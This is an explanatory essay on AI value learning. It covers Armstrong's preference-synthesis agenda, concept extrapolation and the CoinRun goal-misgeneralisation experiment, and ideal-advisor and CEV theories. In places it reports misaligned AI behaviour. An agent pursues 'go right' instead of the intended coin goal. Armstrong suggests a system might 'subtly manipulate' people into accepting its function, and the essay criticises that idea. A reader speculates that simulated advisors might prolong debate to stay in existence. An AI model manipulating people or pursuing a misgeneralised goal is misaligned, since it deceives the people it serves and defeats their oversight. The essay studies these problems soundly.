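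The system then has to put all these preferences on a common scale, because a utility function works equally well if every number in it is doubled. Armstrong admitted he had found no method with all the desired formal properties. In the interview he used mean-max normalisation, which gives the best possible outcome a utility of 1 and the average outcome 0. *Toy model piece #2* shows that, as a side effect, a preference for avoiding one outcome counts far more than a preference for achieving one when the two are added together. With 101 possible outcomes, a preference for one over all the others gives that outcome 1 and each of the rest −0.01. A preference for avoiding one gives that outcome −100 and each of the rest 1. Armstrong was content with this, because avoiding one outcome leaves a hundred others open, whereas insisting on one rules out all the rest.

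After that, the system multiplies each preference by its weight, which is how strongly the person feels, and adds the results. In *Toy model piece #5*, Armstrong described a flaw in this simple addition. In the two-outcome version of the method, each preference adds ½ to the option it favours and takes ½ from the other. Suppose someone prefers apples to pears, and prefers pears to crisps, to cake and to chocolate, all equally strongly. Apples score ½ because they win one comparison, and pears score 1 because they win three and lose one. The system therefore ranks pears first, although the only direct comparison between the two favoured apples.

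Armstrong replaced addition with what he called energy minimising, described in *Toy model piece #5*. Each preference acts like a spring between two options, at rest when their utilities differ by the preference's weight. The method assigns the utilities that strain the springs least. If every weight is 1, apples get 1, pears 0, and the other three options, including crisps, −1, which leaves every spring at rest. If the person then says they prefer apples to crisps, also with a weight of 1, the new spring pulls the gap between the two from 2 closer to 1. That makes sense, since the person has indicated a weaker preference than the gap implied. Under simple addition, the same statement would have widened the gap.

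Armstrong is not very worried about contradictions between a person's preferences, because two preferences are seldom exact opposites and a compromise can usually satisfy most of both. He gives the example of an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

Armstrong treats preferences about one's own identity separately, because they seem more fragile. An example is wanting to understand black holes oneself, rather than wanting some human to understand them. Suppose someone wants to be both a loyal friend and a good scientist. One future scores 9 for science and 1 for friendship, and another scores 4 for each. Adding the scores favours the first future, by 10 to 8, and sacrifices the friendships. Armstrong's default for identity preferences is a smoothed minimum, which depends mainly on the lowest score and so favours the second.

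### Preferences about preferences

People also have meta-preferences, such as "I want to be more generous" or "I would like to be free of bias". In Armstrong's scheme, these change the weights of lower-level preferences.

Suppose that Bob, the long-term smoker whom Steinhardt and Evans found hard to interpret, has a preference for smoking with a weight of 5 and a preference for health with a weight of 4. With no other information, smoking outweighs health by 1. But Bob also wishes that he didn't crave cigarettes, and this meta-preference reduces the weight of his preference for smoking.

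| Cut to the smoking weight | Smoking | Health | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | Smoking wins by 1 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 4 | Smoking wins by 0.5 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 60% | 2 | 4 | Health wins by 2 |

Whether Bob's utility function favours smoking therefore depends on whether the cut is larger or smaller than 20%. The size of the cut depends on how strongly Bob holds the meta-preference and on a rule, not found in Bob's head, for converting that strength into a change in the craving's weight.

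The starting weights also depend on when Bob is asked the hypotheticals. If he has just had a cigarette, smoking might get a weight of 3. The grouping step matters too. "I want to breathe easily" and "I want to see my grandchildren grow up" might count as one preference for health or as two, and two with a weight of 4 each would together outweigh smoking even without a meta-preference.

A compromise can make the weights matter less. Suppose a nicotine product satisfies 80% of Bob's wish to smoke and 90% of his wish for health. At the original weights it scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6, against 5 for smoking and 4 for quitting. After the 60% cut it scores 5.2, against 2 and 4. The product scores highest at every cut in the table. Armstrong expects most conflicts to have a solution of this kind, especially if a very capable system looks for one, but where none exists, the outcome depends on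 the weights.

Meta-preferences can refer to themselves. For example, "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so it could keep increasing its own weight, while "I want complexity in my values" is also simple and could undermine itself. Armstrong avoids these loops by putting meta-preferences in order and letting each affect only those below it. A higher preference doesn't always override a lower one, so a vague wish to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. He admits that genuinely self-referential preferences remain a problem.

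Some meta-preferences concern the procedure itself. A philosopher might want simple preferences to count for more, and the system can act on that by changing the weights. It would not act on "the final function should be simple", because that dictates the result. Armstrong wants the procedure to reach an answer whatever the person thinks, so every step has a default that applies unless the person has strong views. In his example, a person wants a slice of cake but also wants to be thin. By default the long-term wish counts for somewhat more, and a meta-preference for the long term, which many people have, increases the difference. For a dieter with that meta-preference, the final function would usually favour not eating the cake.

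Steiner replied that people "often say things about meta-reasoning that would be disastrous if implemented", and that each extra layer of it made him trust the system less. He thought the scheme needed meta-preferences only because it has no overall model of the person to keep the answers consistent. It asks each question separately and relies on the person's own principles to reconcile the answers, but people are not reliable enough for that. The ordering and the defaults limit the damage that bad principles can do, but they don't identify which principles are bad.

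### Adequate rather than elegant

Armstrong aimed for an adequate result, even if it was ugly. Evolution produced human preferences without a plan, and he saw no reason they should reduce to something neat. Simple values are easy to make consistent, so a procedure that rewards consistency might discard values that people care about. For the same reason, he didn't want people to revise their preferences until they were all consistent, because the results could be arbitrarily far from the ones they started with.

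Steiner had a different complaint, which was that the agenda looked like a list of hand-built parts. In image recognition, researchers spent years building features by hand, and then much larger networks with almost no hand-built features did better. The computer scientist Rich Sutton calls this the bitter lesson. Steiner compared the agenda to drawing the blueprint of a dam before learning how water, steel and concrete behave.

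When his interviewer at the Future of Life Institute raised Sutton's essay, Armstrong answered that researchers in image recognition know what success is, so they can try a hand-made rule and drop it if the system doesn't label more pictures correctly. Nobody has a list of correct human values to check a learner's output against, so no amount of data will show whether a rule such as "don't oversimplify" helps. This is a good answer for the second part of the agenda. It is weaker for symbol grounding, because Armstrong himself proposes to test theories there by how well they predict, and a large network might well find better concepts than a person could write down.

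A related objection is that a superintelligent system would learn what people want as it learns about everything else, so the only task is to make it care. Armstrong replied that "what humans say they want" and what they would agree to after reflection are facts about the world, but "what humans want" is not a fact until someone adds an assumption about what the phrase means. As in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, predicting Bob perfectly would not determine which of his reactions the system should serve.

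### Why a utility function

Human preferences are nothing like a utility function, but Armstrong wants to turn them into one because utility functions are stable and easy to transfer from one agent to another. If someone prefers cherry pie to chocolate mousse, maple pie to cherry pie, and mousse to maple pie, a series of offers can lead them in a circle. People notice and stop, but where they stop depends on the order of the offers. As people gain more control over their own minds, Armstrong expects this kind of pressure to make their preferences consistent anyway. He would rather choose a consistent version carefully now than leave it to chance.

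One reader agreed that some formal synthesis was necessary but was not convinced that a utility function was the right form. Suppose a designer wants a robot that accepts correction, and has a detector that scores decision processes by how correctable they are. To express this as a utility function, the designer has to convert states of the world into decision processes and scores into utilities, and each conversion can introduce further errors.

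Armstrong holds that a utility function can represent almost any pattern of preferences, including ones that seem absurd. A set of moral rules can become a function that gives 1 for obeying every rule and 0 for breaking any. If a person wants their preferences to depend on the order in which they meet things, the function can take that order into account. This answers the worry about what a utility function can express, but Armstrong conceded that something might get lost in practice when someone constructs the function.

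*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the more basic criticism that preferences shouldn't be the foundation of alignment at all, partly because a utility function leaves no room for values that can't be measured against each other. The friend who is also a scientist may have no common scale for friendship and discovery. If the person's judgements don't contain one, Armstrong's procedure will still produce one from defaults.

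### Synthesis and discovery

Armstrong writes of synthesising the utility function because he doesn't believe that it already exists to be discovered. Some moral philosophers hold that a single correct function exists, but none of their theories includes an effective method for finding it. He thinks it would be very dangerous to treat the task as discovery without such a method.

In *Preference synthesis illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) tried preference synthesis on himself by ranking the Star Wars films. He had no ranking in mind beforehand, so he built one from various arguments and partial orderings. He thought he would have produced a substantially different list in another mood, though some judgements, such as the quality of *The Empire Strikes Back*, would have stayed the same. His discussion with another commenter, Gordon Seidoh Worley, raised the question of whether the principles he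 applied were genuine meta-preferences. The same doubt applies to Bob's wish not to crave cigarettes, which he may have picked up from a poster in a doctor's waiting room.

Another reader pointed out that if the function exists only in the AI's model of a person, there are no further "actual preferences" to check it against. The reader found this liberating, but thought that telling people they don't have actual preferences would be a public relations problem. Armstrong suggested telling them that they don't have *consistent* preferences, and that the system will look for a good approximation to all their contradictions.

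The synthesis is then an example of what Infante and colleagues call regularisation. It has the same drawback, because a powerful system would also optimise for the modeller's arbitrary choices. Armstrong responds that those choices shouldn't matter much.

### The safety of a rough version

He illustrated this with two moral theories. Total utilitarians want the largest sum of happiness, and average utilitarians want the highest average. Someone torn equally between the two has no strong feelings about whether the split is 50/50 or 45/55. A powerful system would create very different worlds from these two splits, and each world would be very bad by the standard of the other split. But if one of the worlds would be acceptable to the person as they are now, Armstrong thinks the other should be too. He made this a test of the whole approach, which fails if small changes in the procedure lead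 to disaster.

Armstrong is optimistic because the synthesis uses all of a person's preferences, including very general ones such as "don't kill everyone". If preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth somehow combined into a plan to kill everyone, that strong preference would push the result away from it. He also argued that this protection survives rough approximation. For example, anyone can see that people don't want total loneliness. A very intelligent system can see this too, so it will not abolish all meaningful human contact just because contact is sometimes painful and people prefer to avoid pain.

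One reader pointed out a gap in this argument. As the reader understood the plan, people would build a procedure that produces a utility function, then give the function to an AI system. The system's intelligence would then be no reason to trust the function, because the system had no part in making it. If the procedure mistakenly left out the need for company, a highly intelligent system would understand that people hate loneliness and impose it anyway.

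Armstrong replied that he had been comparing an ideal synthesis with an approximation to it. The designers would give the system the definition of the ideal, the grounding of its terms, and a list of valid ways to approximate it. The system would use its intelligence to get as close to the ideal as it could, much as a statistician approximates a calculation that is too long to do exactly. This works only if the definition is right. When asked how anyone could be confident of that, he pointed to the arguments in the rest of the agenda and said more research was needed.

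Even with a good definition, the argument applies only to disasters that people would recognise. Armstrong finds it hard to imagine a failure that people would clearly see as incompatible with their preferences but a smart system would not. The more troubling case is a failure that people wouldn't see because their concepts no longer apply. In his example, someone breeds a race of people who strongly want to be slaves but don't enjoy it. Most intuitions about slavery assume that the slaves are unwilling, so they don't settle whether this is worse or better than ordinary slavery. Armstrong calls human values contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and considers only the last of these faults really hard.

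As a precaution, Armstrong would limit the future to situations that existing moral categories can handle. The world of *Star Trek* would qualify because, despite its technology, the characters face decisions that a present-day audience understands. He would give less weight to preferences about extreme situations and slightly penalise ambiguous situations. This is sensible if strange futures are more likely to be terrible than wonderful, which Armstrong believes but has not shown.

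### Rejected results and cruel people

Armstrong's biggest worries are about what happens after the synthesis. If a machine tells someone "this is what you really prefer", he expects the person to reject the result, whatever it is, because people don't like others to settle their morality for them. He compared this with the self-referring sentences that the logician Kurt Gödel used, since the best synthesis for such a person is always one that nobody has carried out.

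Armstrong suggested that the system propose a first version of the function and refine it together with the person. He also suggested that if the function were known to be fairly safe, one might want the system to "subtly manipulate" the person into accepting it. A reader asked why the system shouldn't let people change the function when they object, and warned that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust it even less. The objection is strong because Armstrong kept his hypotheticals short to stop the system from altering the person's values, yet here he would let it alter them to fit its own output.

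Armstrong's other worry was that a fixed utility function seems to rule out moral growth, and many people want to go on improving. Some growth is still possible. For example, a person who wants whatever political system makes people flourish can learn that it is anarchism, and become an anarchist without changing any deeper value. But Armstrong acknowledged that this doesn't capture everything people mean by moral progress, and that he had no definition of moral progress that would exclude random drift.

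Even when the procedure works as intended, it can produce a cruel utility function, because it removes a person's factual errors but keeps their character. A bigoted or selfish person gets a bigoted or selfish utility function. Armstrong's answer is that someone would still have to combine this function with everyone else's, and could remove the wish to harm others at that stage. *Combining individual preference utility functions* observes that many people's preferences concern how other people live, including which religion or culture they follow, so simply adding everyone's functions together is open to objection. It is also hard to decide which wishes to remove. Wanting an opponent to lose at chess and wanting to lower someone into boiling acid are both wishes for another person to do badly, but only the second is unacceptable. Whoever decides will be making a moral judgement that the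 procedure was supposed to obtain from people.

### The toy model and Armstrong's estimate

Armstrong estimated at least a 10% chance that the agenda would lead to safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other approaches. One such approach is to build systems that have little impact on the world. These systems need to know at least which effects people consider important, because starting a nuclear war and switching on an orange light both have effects that spread indefinitely. He saw no large conceptual holes in the agenda, but added that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who hoped to make great progress on AI in one summer, could have said the same of their plan.

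Four months later he worked through the whole procedure in *Full toy model for preference learning*. The example uses a robot in place of a person. The robot has a thousand time steps to sort blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") from a conveyor belt into bins. Armstrong gave it partial preferences. It prefers a rube in the rube bin to a rube on the floor, and a rube on the floor to one on the belt. It cares less about bleggs. The strength of each preference varies with how one asks about it.

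The synthesis produced a sensible function for the bins and a strange one for the belt. The robot cared so little about bleggs that its preference for the floor over the belt vanished. It still disliked seeing a blegg move along the belt, so it could rank places on the belt against each other but not against places elsewhere. A default rule gave both groups of places the same average value, so the function rated a blegg at the start of the belt above the average blegg elsewhere, although the robot's preferences gave no basis for this.

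The robot's meta-preferences then changed the function. One meta-preference, that only the bins should matter, removed the belt. Another, that bleggs and rubes should count equally, made them count almost equally. Armstrong also gave the robot a colleague. At the start, the robot expected to care equally about both robots' work, but when asked halfway through, it wanted its own score to catch up with its colleague's first. If the robot had a meta-preference for following its later judgements, the synthesis could use what those judgements would actually be instead of the robot's wrong predictions.

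The exercise shows that the second part of the agenda can run from start to finish and produce an answer. Along the way, a default produced a value that nobody held, which disappeared only because Armstrong had given the robot a suitable meta-preference. The exercise doesn't test the first part, because he wrote down the robot's preferences and their weights himself and assumed that its symbols were already grounded. With a human, the system would have to find these things out. One reader thought the model of a person needed another layer, since people make systematic errors they don't know about when they report how strongly they feel, such as using a scale inconsistently.

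Near the end, purple cubes and purple eggs arrive on the belt. The robot could ignore them, treat a purple cube as partly a rube, or use the two spare bins for in-between objects, and all three options fit its earlier preferences equally well. Next, objects that float, glow or change shape arrive, along with a button that stops any more from appearing. A robot that cares only about the bins has no reason to press the button, but a cautious robot that still dislikes losing things off the end of the belt might press it, in case some of the new objects count as rubes. Armstrong later worked on how concepts should extend to objects like these at the company Aligned AI, and discussed that work in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

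## Extending learned goals to new situations: the CoinRun test

The purple cubes in Armstrong's toy model are a small example of the problem he worked on from 2022 at Aligned AI, which he co-founded. A goal learned in familiar situations can often be extended to new ones in several ways, and nothing in the familiar situations gives a reason to choose one over another.

### When concepts come apart

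People once defined death as the heart stopping. A stopped heart was easy to check for, and the other features of death, such as permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain, nearly always came with it. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart during operations from which the patient could recover. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, imagine a police AI that still uses the old definition and arrests heart transplant surgeons. The usual standard today is brain death, which would also need revising if doctors learned to rebuild brains.

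Franklin and colleagues say model splintering occurs when the world changes so much that a concept no longer applies as it did, because features that used to occur together have separated. They think it can happen to any concept outside mathematics, since ordinary concepts refer to bundles of correlated features. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. They call this value extrapolation when the concept is a goal or value.

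An image classifier can have the same problem. In *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, Thomas and Eli describe a classifier trained on pictures that show every lion in a desert and every husky in snow. It could learn to distinguish lions from huskies or sand from snow, and either rule would fit every picture. The two rules give different answers for a husky in the desert, and more pictures of the original kind would not show which rule the designers meant.

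Ordinary training usually produces the simplest rule that fits the training data, with no sign that another rule would also fit. Franklin and colleagues mention a medical classifier that was detecting chest drains in X-rays when it seemed to be detecting collapsed lungs. Doctors insert these drains to treat a collapsed lung, so the classifier was useless for diagnosis.

### Finding the candidate goals

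Armstrong plans to generate the different goals that fit the old data and then choose among them. The system generates these goals using unlabelled data from the new setting, meaning examples that nobody has marked as right or wrong.

In the AXRP interview, he explained why this data helps, using pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other. Every training picture has two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could rely on the upper left curve of a zero or on hundreds of other details. New pictures with a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can vary separately. If the new pictures instead joined half of a zero to half of a one, the system would need to consider different features.

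In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman applied the method to an old and probably untrue story about a military tank detector that had only learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. They trained a classifier on bright pictures of tanks and dark pictures of empty forests. It separated these perfectly, then failed on new pictures in which brightness and tanks were no longer correlated. Their algorithm used the new pictures, without labels, to produce a second classifier that did pick out the tanks. A person could see how the two classifiers differed just by looking at the pictures on which they disagreed most.

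Aligned AI also released a test for other researchers, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" written on them and unsmiling faces have "SAD". In some of the unlabelled pictures, the word and the face conflict. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for faces and another for words. When 10% of the unlabelled pictures contained a conflict, the company's method scored 92.5%, while mostly random behaviour can score 75%.

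A commenter thought this was a clustering problem. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, find the two that match the labelled pictures, and build both classifiers from there. If that didn't work well, the commenter added, a system prepared for every possible split would need more than two classifiers. In the test, the algorithm is given the number of features to find, two, in advance, which a system entering a new situation would not have.

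Once a system has candidate goals, it can ask a person which is right. The answer tells it what the intended task was, which is more useful than a label for one puzzling picture. The system can also act cautiously by pursuing a mixture of the candidates. Suppose it has learned from videos of happy people and can't tell whether to make people happy or to make more such videos. It has 100 units of resources, and each unit spent on a goal scores one point for that goal. If it adds the two scores, every division gives 100, so it might spend everything on videos. Armstrong suggested adding the logarithms of the scores instead. An even split then gives 7.8, while 99 units for videos and one for people gives only 4.6. He described this kind of mixture as a placeholder for a better method.

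### The experiment

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids lava and monsters, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Di Langosco and colleagues used it in 2022 to study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. During training the coin is always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. Agents trained on these levels tend to go right and ignore the coin when it is somewhere else.

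Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested whether Aligned AI's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE, could find the intended goal. The procedure had five steps:

1. ACE received examples from the training levels of situations that did and did not earn a reward. Each example combined the last two screen images with a strip of grey that encoded the agent's action.
2. The agent explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right, and saved the images from its first 50 steps. It received no information about rewards there.
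3. ACE compared the old and new images and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the coin.
5. The agent practised on the new levels for 100,000 steps, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

A "prudent" version maximised the average of the two candidates without help from a person. Armstrong and colleagues compared both versions with a standard agent, trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, and with a baseline that moved and jumped to the right at random. They tested the agents on 50,000 further levels with the coin in random places.

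| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin | Points above random movement |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement to the right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE with one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The random-movement baseline got the coin on more than half the levels because the coin was often in its path. The standard agent did slightly better, probably only because it had learned to avoid obstacles. On one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back and took the coin. Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE's result as a more than fourfold improvement, but this compares how far each agent exceeded random movement. The share of levels on which the agent got the coin rose from 59% with the standard agent to 72% with ACE.

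Only the ACE agents practised on levels where the coin had moved, so some of the gain could come from practice rather than a changed goal. Giving a standard agent the same practice, with "go right" as its reward, would have helped to separate the two effects. But the goal very probably did change, because 100,000 steps are few next to 200 million, and practice at going right would not make an agent turn back for a coin. It is harder to judge how well the agent learned the new goal, because the paper has no score for an agent trained on the true reward with coins in random places. Monsters and lava might account for most of the remaining 28% of levels, or only a few of them.

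Thomas, who wrote most of the overview that describes the lions and huskies, had doubted that the approach would work with deep learning, because finding the right goal is not enough to make a trained network pursue it. The CoinRun result partly eases this doubt, since the agent's behaviour did follow the chosen reward. But the agent practised and was tested on the same kind of level, so it could have learned a new shortcut that would fail in a third kind, just as "go right" failed in the second.

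### After CoinRun

Other researchers cannot repeat the experiment from the paper alone, because ACE is proprietary and the paper describes its inputs and outputs but not the algorithm. The scores are hard to compare with those of Di Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline, though one of those researchers agreed the new scoring was reasonable. Armstrong told Fortune (2023) that he had seen good progress with half as many examples, and that the company hoped eventually to need none. The paper left for later work a version that could choose the right goal without human help.

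One reader of the announcement argued that an AI system able to do science would notice that two goals fit its past rewards and run an experiment to tell them apart, and that a system unable to do this would not be very dangerous. But in the new CoinRun levels, trying both goals would not show the system which one was intended, because neither earns a reward. The system would have to ask someone, and it would also need a reason to adopt the answer as its goal.

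Three years later, Armstrong was seeking support for a new research programme or company. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) builds on the work at Aligned AI but lists demonstrations on toy problems among the things still to be produced. Armstrong wants a system that can notice when a situation differs from its training in a way that matters for values, choose the relevant concepts, and then reach a good decision. CoinRun did not test whether ACE could notice such differences, because the experimenters told it which levels were new.

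Armstrong also warns that a classifier trained on enough pictures would pass tests like the husky one without any special ability to extend concepts, because a husky in the desert would no longer be new to it. If a current image model passes these old tests, that is therefore weak evidence about how it would extend a value. He expects research on extending values to make AI systems more capable in general, and prefers a company for this work partly because it could keep dangerous methods private. Keeping methods private would again make independent checks difficult.

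Concept extrapolation also remains a problem for other approaches. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers whether to stop updating an AI system's desires at some point, so that they don't fit its training signal too closely. The fixed desires would still have to apply to new situations, and the essay lists concept extrapolation among the new problems that stopping creates. It offers no elegant solution.

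### From coins to freedom

The CoinRun test had a right answer that its designers knew and a person could recognise from a picture. Values such as freedom may extend to new situations in many ways, with no agreed answer. One reader of Armstrong's work worried that a complicated, abstract concept inside an advanced AI system could split into two equally obscure ones, and that nobody could print a picture of each and ask a person to choose.

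Armstrong told AXRP that asking a person is only a stopgap for current systems. He thinks getting a good candidate goal onto the list is harder, and that most of the problem is solved once a system is choosing between happy people and videos of happy people. This is reasonable when anyone can see which candidate is better. Asking helps less when the goal depends on what counts as a "person", because people already disagree about embryos and would probably disagree about a computer copy of someone's mind. A system also could not collect unlabelled examples of life among copied minds before any existed, the way ACE collected images from 50 harmless levels.

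Armstrong accepts that a concept may have more than one legitimate successor. Energy had a fairly clear successor when relativity replaced Newton's physics. Temperature has at least two, the quantity physicists define and the feeling of being hot or cold. He thinks human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is clear, but would be much harder to apply if many Neanderthals were still alive.

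Armstrong does not think any theory shows that extrapolating human values must succeed or must fail. He believes human value has no true essence for a system to find or miss, so he regards the question as mainly experimental. His favourite example of success is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the original authors did not intend. But people today call this a success by standards that the same history gave them. Armstrong acknowledged that this is circular, because what counts as extending a value well is itself a value judgement, which also has to be extended. CoinRun did not have this problem, because the experimenters could measure success by counting coins.

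He therefore aims for any adequate continuation that people could survive, and expects cautious mixtures to find one. Few people could say how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but almost no plausible answer leads to a world without art or without people. Many balances between liberty and freedom from pain would also produce very good worlds.

His interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a case in which mixing fails. Filan wants a high bank balance. Everything he has wanted so far is consistent with always wanting a high balance, but also with wanting a low one as soon as the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length. Past that length, the two goals are exact opposites, so no compromise is possible, and averaging them would leave a system indifferent to his balance.

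Armstrong replied that a real reversal should leave some trace beforehand, such as plans to cash out. Without such a trace, the system should ignore the possibility, much as scientists ignore the theory that gravity will reverse next Tuesday. It could favour simple continuations, and use the evidence that Filan's other values don't flip this way and that people say they don't want their values to flip. A programmer could also add a rule against reversals that happen for no reason.

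Such a rule must specify what counts as a reason. Filan said that the longer blockchain should change nothing, while an event that switched off everyone's consciousness should change almost everything. Armstrong agreed that people easily tell the two apart, and that they do so using their own judgement about what matters.

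## What a person would want after reflection

If extending a value depends on a person's own judgement, a system could try to predict what that judgement would be at its best. Several proposals define a person's actual values as what they would want if they knew more and had time to think. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered this idea in 1874, and later philosophers ran into many of the difficulties that AI researchers now face. Armstrong relied on first reactions instead of reflection, because long reflection can create new preferences.

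### The informed advisor

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes a dehydrated traveller named Lonnie who wants a glass of milk. Milk is hard to digest and would make him feel worse. If Lonnie knew everything about his condition, he would want his actual self to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for him. Railton identifies a person's good with what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning.

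The definition needs the word "want" twice because it describes what a fully informed version of a person would want the real person to want, which can differ from what that version wants for itself. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives the example of someone who would like to see a film but doesn't know when it starts. A fully informed version of this person already knows the time and has no wish to look it up, but would advise the real person to look it up. The philosopher Connie Rosati named such accounts ideal advisor theories.

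These theories include a mistake model. They treat a desire as a mistake if the person has it only because of ignorance or bad reasoning, and as a value if the person would still have it without those faults. This works for Lonnie, who wants milk because he wrongly believes it will make him feel better. The dieter is a harder case because they already know what cake does. Vivid information might make tomorrow's regret feel as real as tonight's cake, but it might also make the cake more tempting.

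### Comparing whole lives

An advisor who recommends one life over another has to know what both would be like. Rosati argued that nobody could know this for some choices. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, contrasts choosing between licorice and peach ice cream with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Eating licorice ice cream leaves a person's tastes as they were, but either life changes what the person is able to feel. An advisor who fully appreciated both lives would have to be so changeable that no stable personality remained to prefer one. Norlin replied that Rosati had shown only that such an advisor is hard to imagine. He added that her arguments target theories in which the advisor knows everything there is to know, and that she might accept a theory in which the advisor knows everything this particular person can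 know.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also concluded that the approach is unworkable. As *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* explains, the argument starts from the claims that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. The advisor's best option would be to live each life in turn, with amnesia after each, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, and the process might drive the advisor mad. Stipulating that the advisor stays sane might not help, because anyone who did might be too different from the person to speak for them. The advisor might also find the real person's life so limited that it recommends death, much as people might misjudge life after a brain injury by comparing it with life before.

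Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, replied in the discussion of that essay that the person living a life is not always the right judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want a system to treat that as a reason to give him any. He would rather use his current values to judge accurate descriptions of possible lives, which removes the need for amnesia. But he admitted that a system would still have to work out how much weight his current values give to the wants of a very different future self. For example, someone indifferent to music might want to trust the musician they could become, but not the addict. Both would speak warmly of their lives, so the person needs some other way to decide which one to trust.

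Yudkowsky blamed loss aversion for the advice to die. People tend to feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, so an advisor used to a perfect existence would see an ordinary life as an enormous loss. A consistent utility function does not measure outcomes against what someone is used to, so it would not produce this bias.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests replacing the single advisor with a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A system would simulate many versions of the person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and let some of them vote and trade. No member has to live more than one life, but members may therefore misjudge the lives they have not lived. Someone must also choose the members. If most possible lives would drive the person mad, a random selection would produce a mad majority. One reader suspected that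 members might prolong the debate to stay in existence, or vote for whichever life would make the person more like them.

The essay's defence is that a philosophical definition of value has to be right in every case, while a system that estimates a person's values needs only reasonable accuracy. This is fair if the system gives advice, but reasonable accuracy may not be enough if the system will maximise the estimate.

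### Why the advisor should count

Even if an ideal advisor is possible, the person may have no reason to listen. Rosati held that what is good for someone must connect with what they care about. For example, the advisor needs empathy to understand how a blunt person's remarks hurt their friends. If the blunt person has no empathy, the advisor's wishes may move them no more than an imaginary chocolate-lover's wishes move someone who hates chocolate. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the advisor can reasonably want the person to want only what the person could rationally come to want. That limits the advisor to advice it could reliably explain to the person.

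The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who bases value on desire should idealise desires at all. He compared idealising them to changing the battery in a watch, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be correct, and nobody would have a reason to improve it. Enoch suspected that people who idealise desires are assuming a right answer independent of those desires.

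Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replied that the purpose of idealising is to give people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. Someone testing which ice cream a person likes best will cleanse the person's palate between flavours, without having a view about which should win. This is a convincing reason to correct false beliefs and fill in missing experience. It doesn't justify giving the dieter more self-control, because someone with a weak will can still have an accurate idea of what eating cake is like.

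### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an aim for a superintelligent system that includes changes of this more questionable kind. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) covers all of humanity, but most of it can be explained with one person. Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is there. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A, but his "volition" is for box B. To find a person's volition, the system starts with a model of the person's mind and changes it in four ways.

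| Change to the model | Yudkowsky's illustration | Possible effect on the dieter |
|---|---|---|
| Knows more | Fred learns which box holds the diamond | Little, as the dieter has no false belief to correct |
| Thinks faster | Someone finds a simple way to reach a banana, not an elaborate one | Finds a way to enjoy parties without being near cake |
| Is more the person they wished they were | Fred loses his hatred of Steve and no longer wants to kill him | Craves cake less and chooses fruit |
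| Has grown up further together with others | The model develops among other people, not alone in a padded cell | Depends on the company |

In the example with Steve, Fred says that he must kill Steve to protect other people. The system examines Fred's mind and finds that his real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. When the system reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, the modeled Fred is horrified by the plan. Armstrong's meta-preferences similarly let a person's wish about their own wants reduce a craving. Both methods produce a kinder Fred only because he wishes to be kinder. If he wished to be more ruthless, adjusting the model to fit that wish might strengthen his commitment to the plan.

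Yudkowsky later described the basic operation in his comments on ideal advisors. The system builds a model that predicts the person's decisions, separates their ultimate values from their beliefs, substitutes its own more accurate beliefs, and runs the model again. If the person was about to drink bleach because they thought it was water, the corrected model predicts that they would choose water. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is a problem for this operation, because even if a model predicts every decision perfectly, we may not be able to tell which parts of it are values. Yudkowsky recognised that an accurate model would be very messy, and that getting coherent advice from it would be hard.

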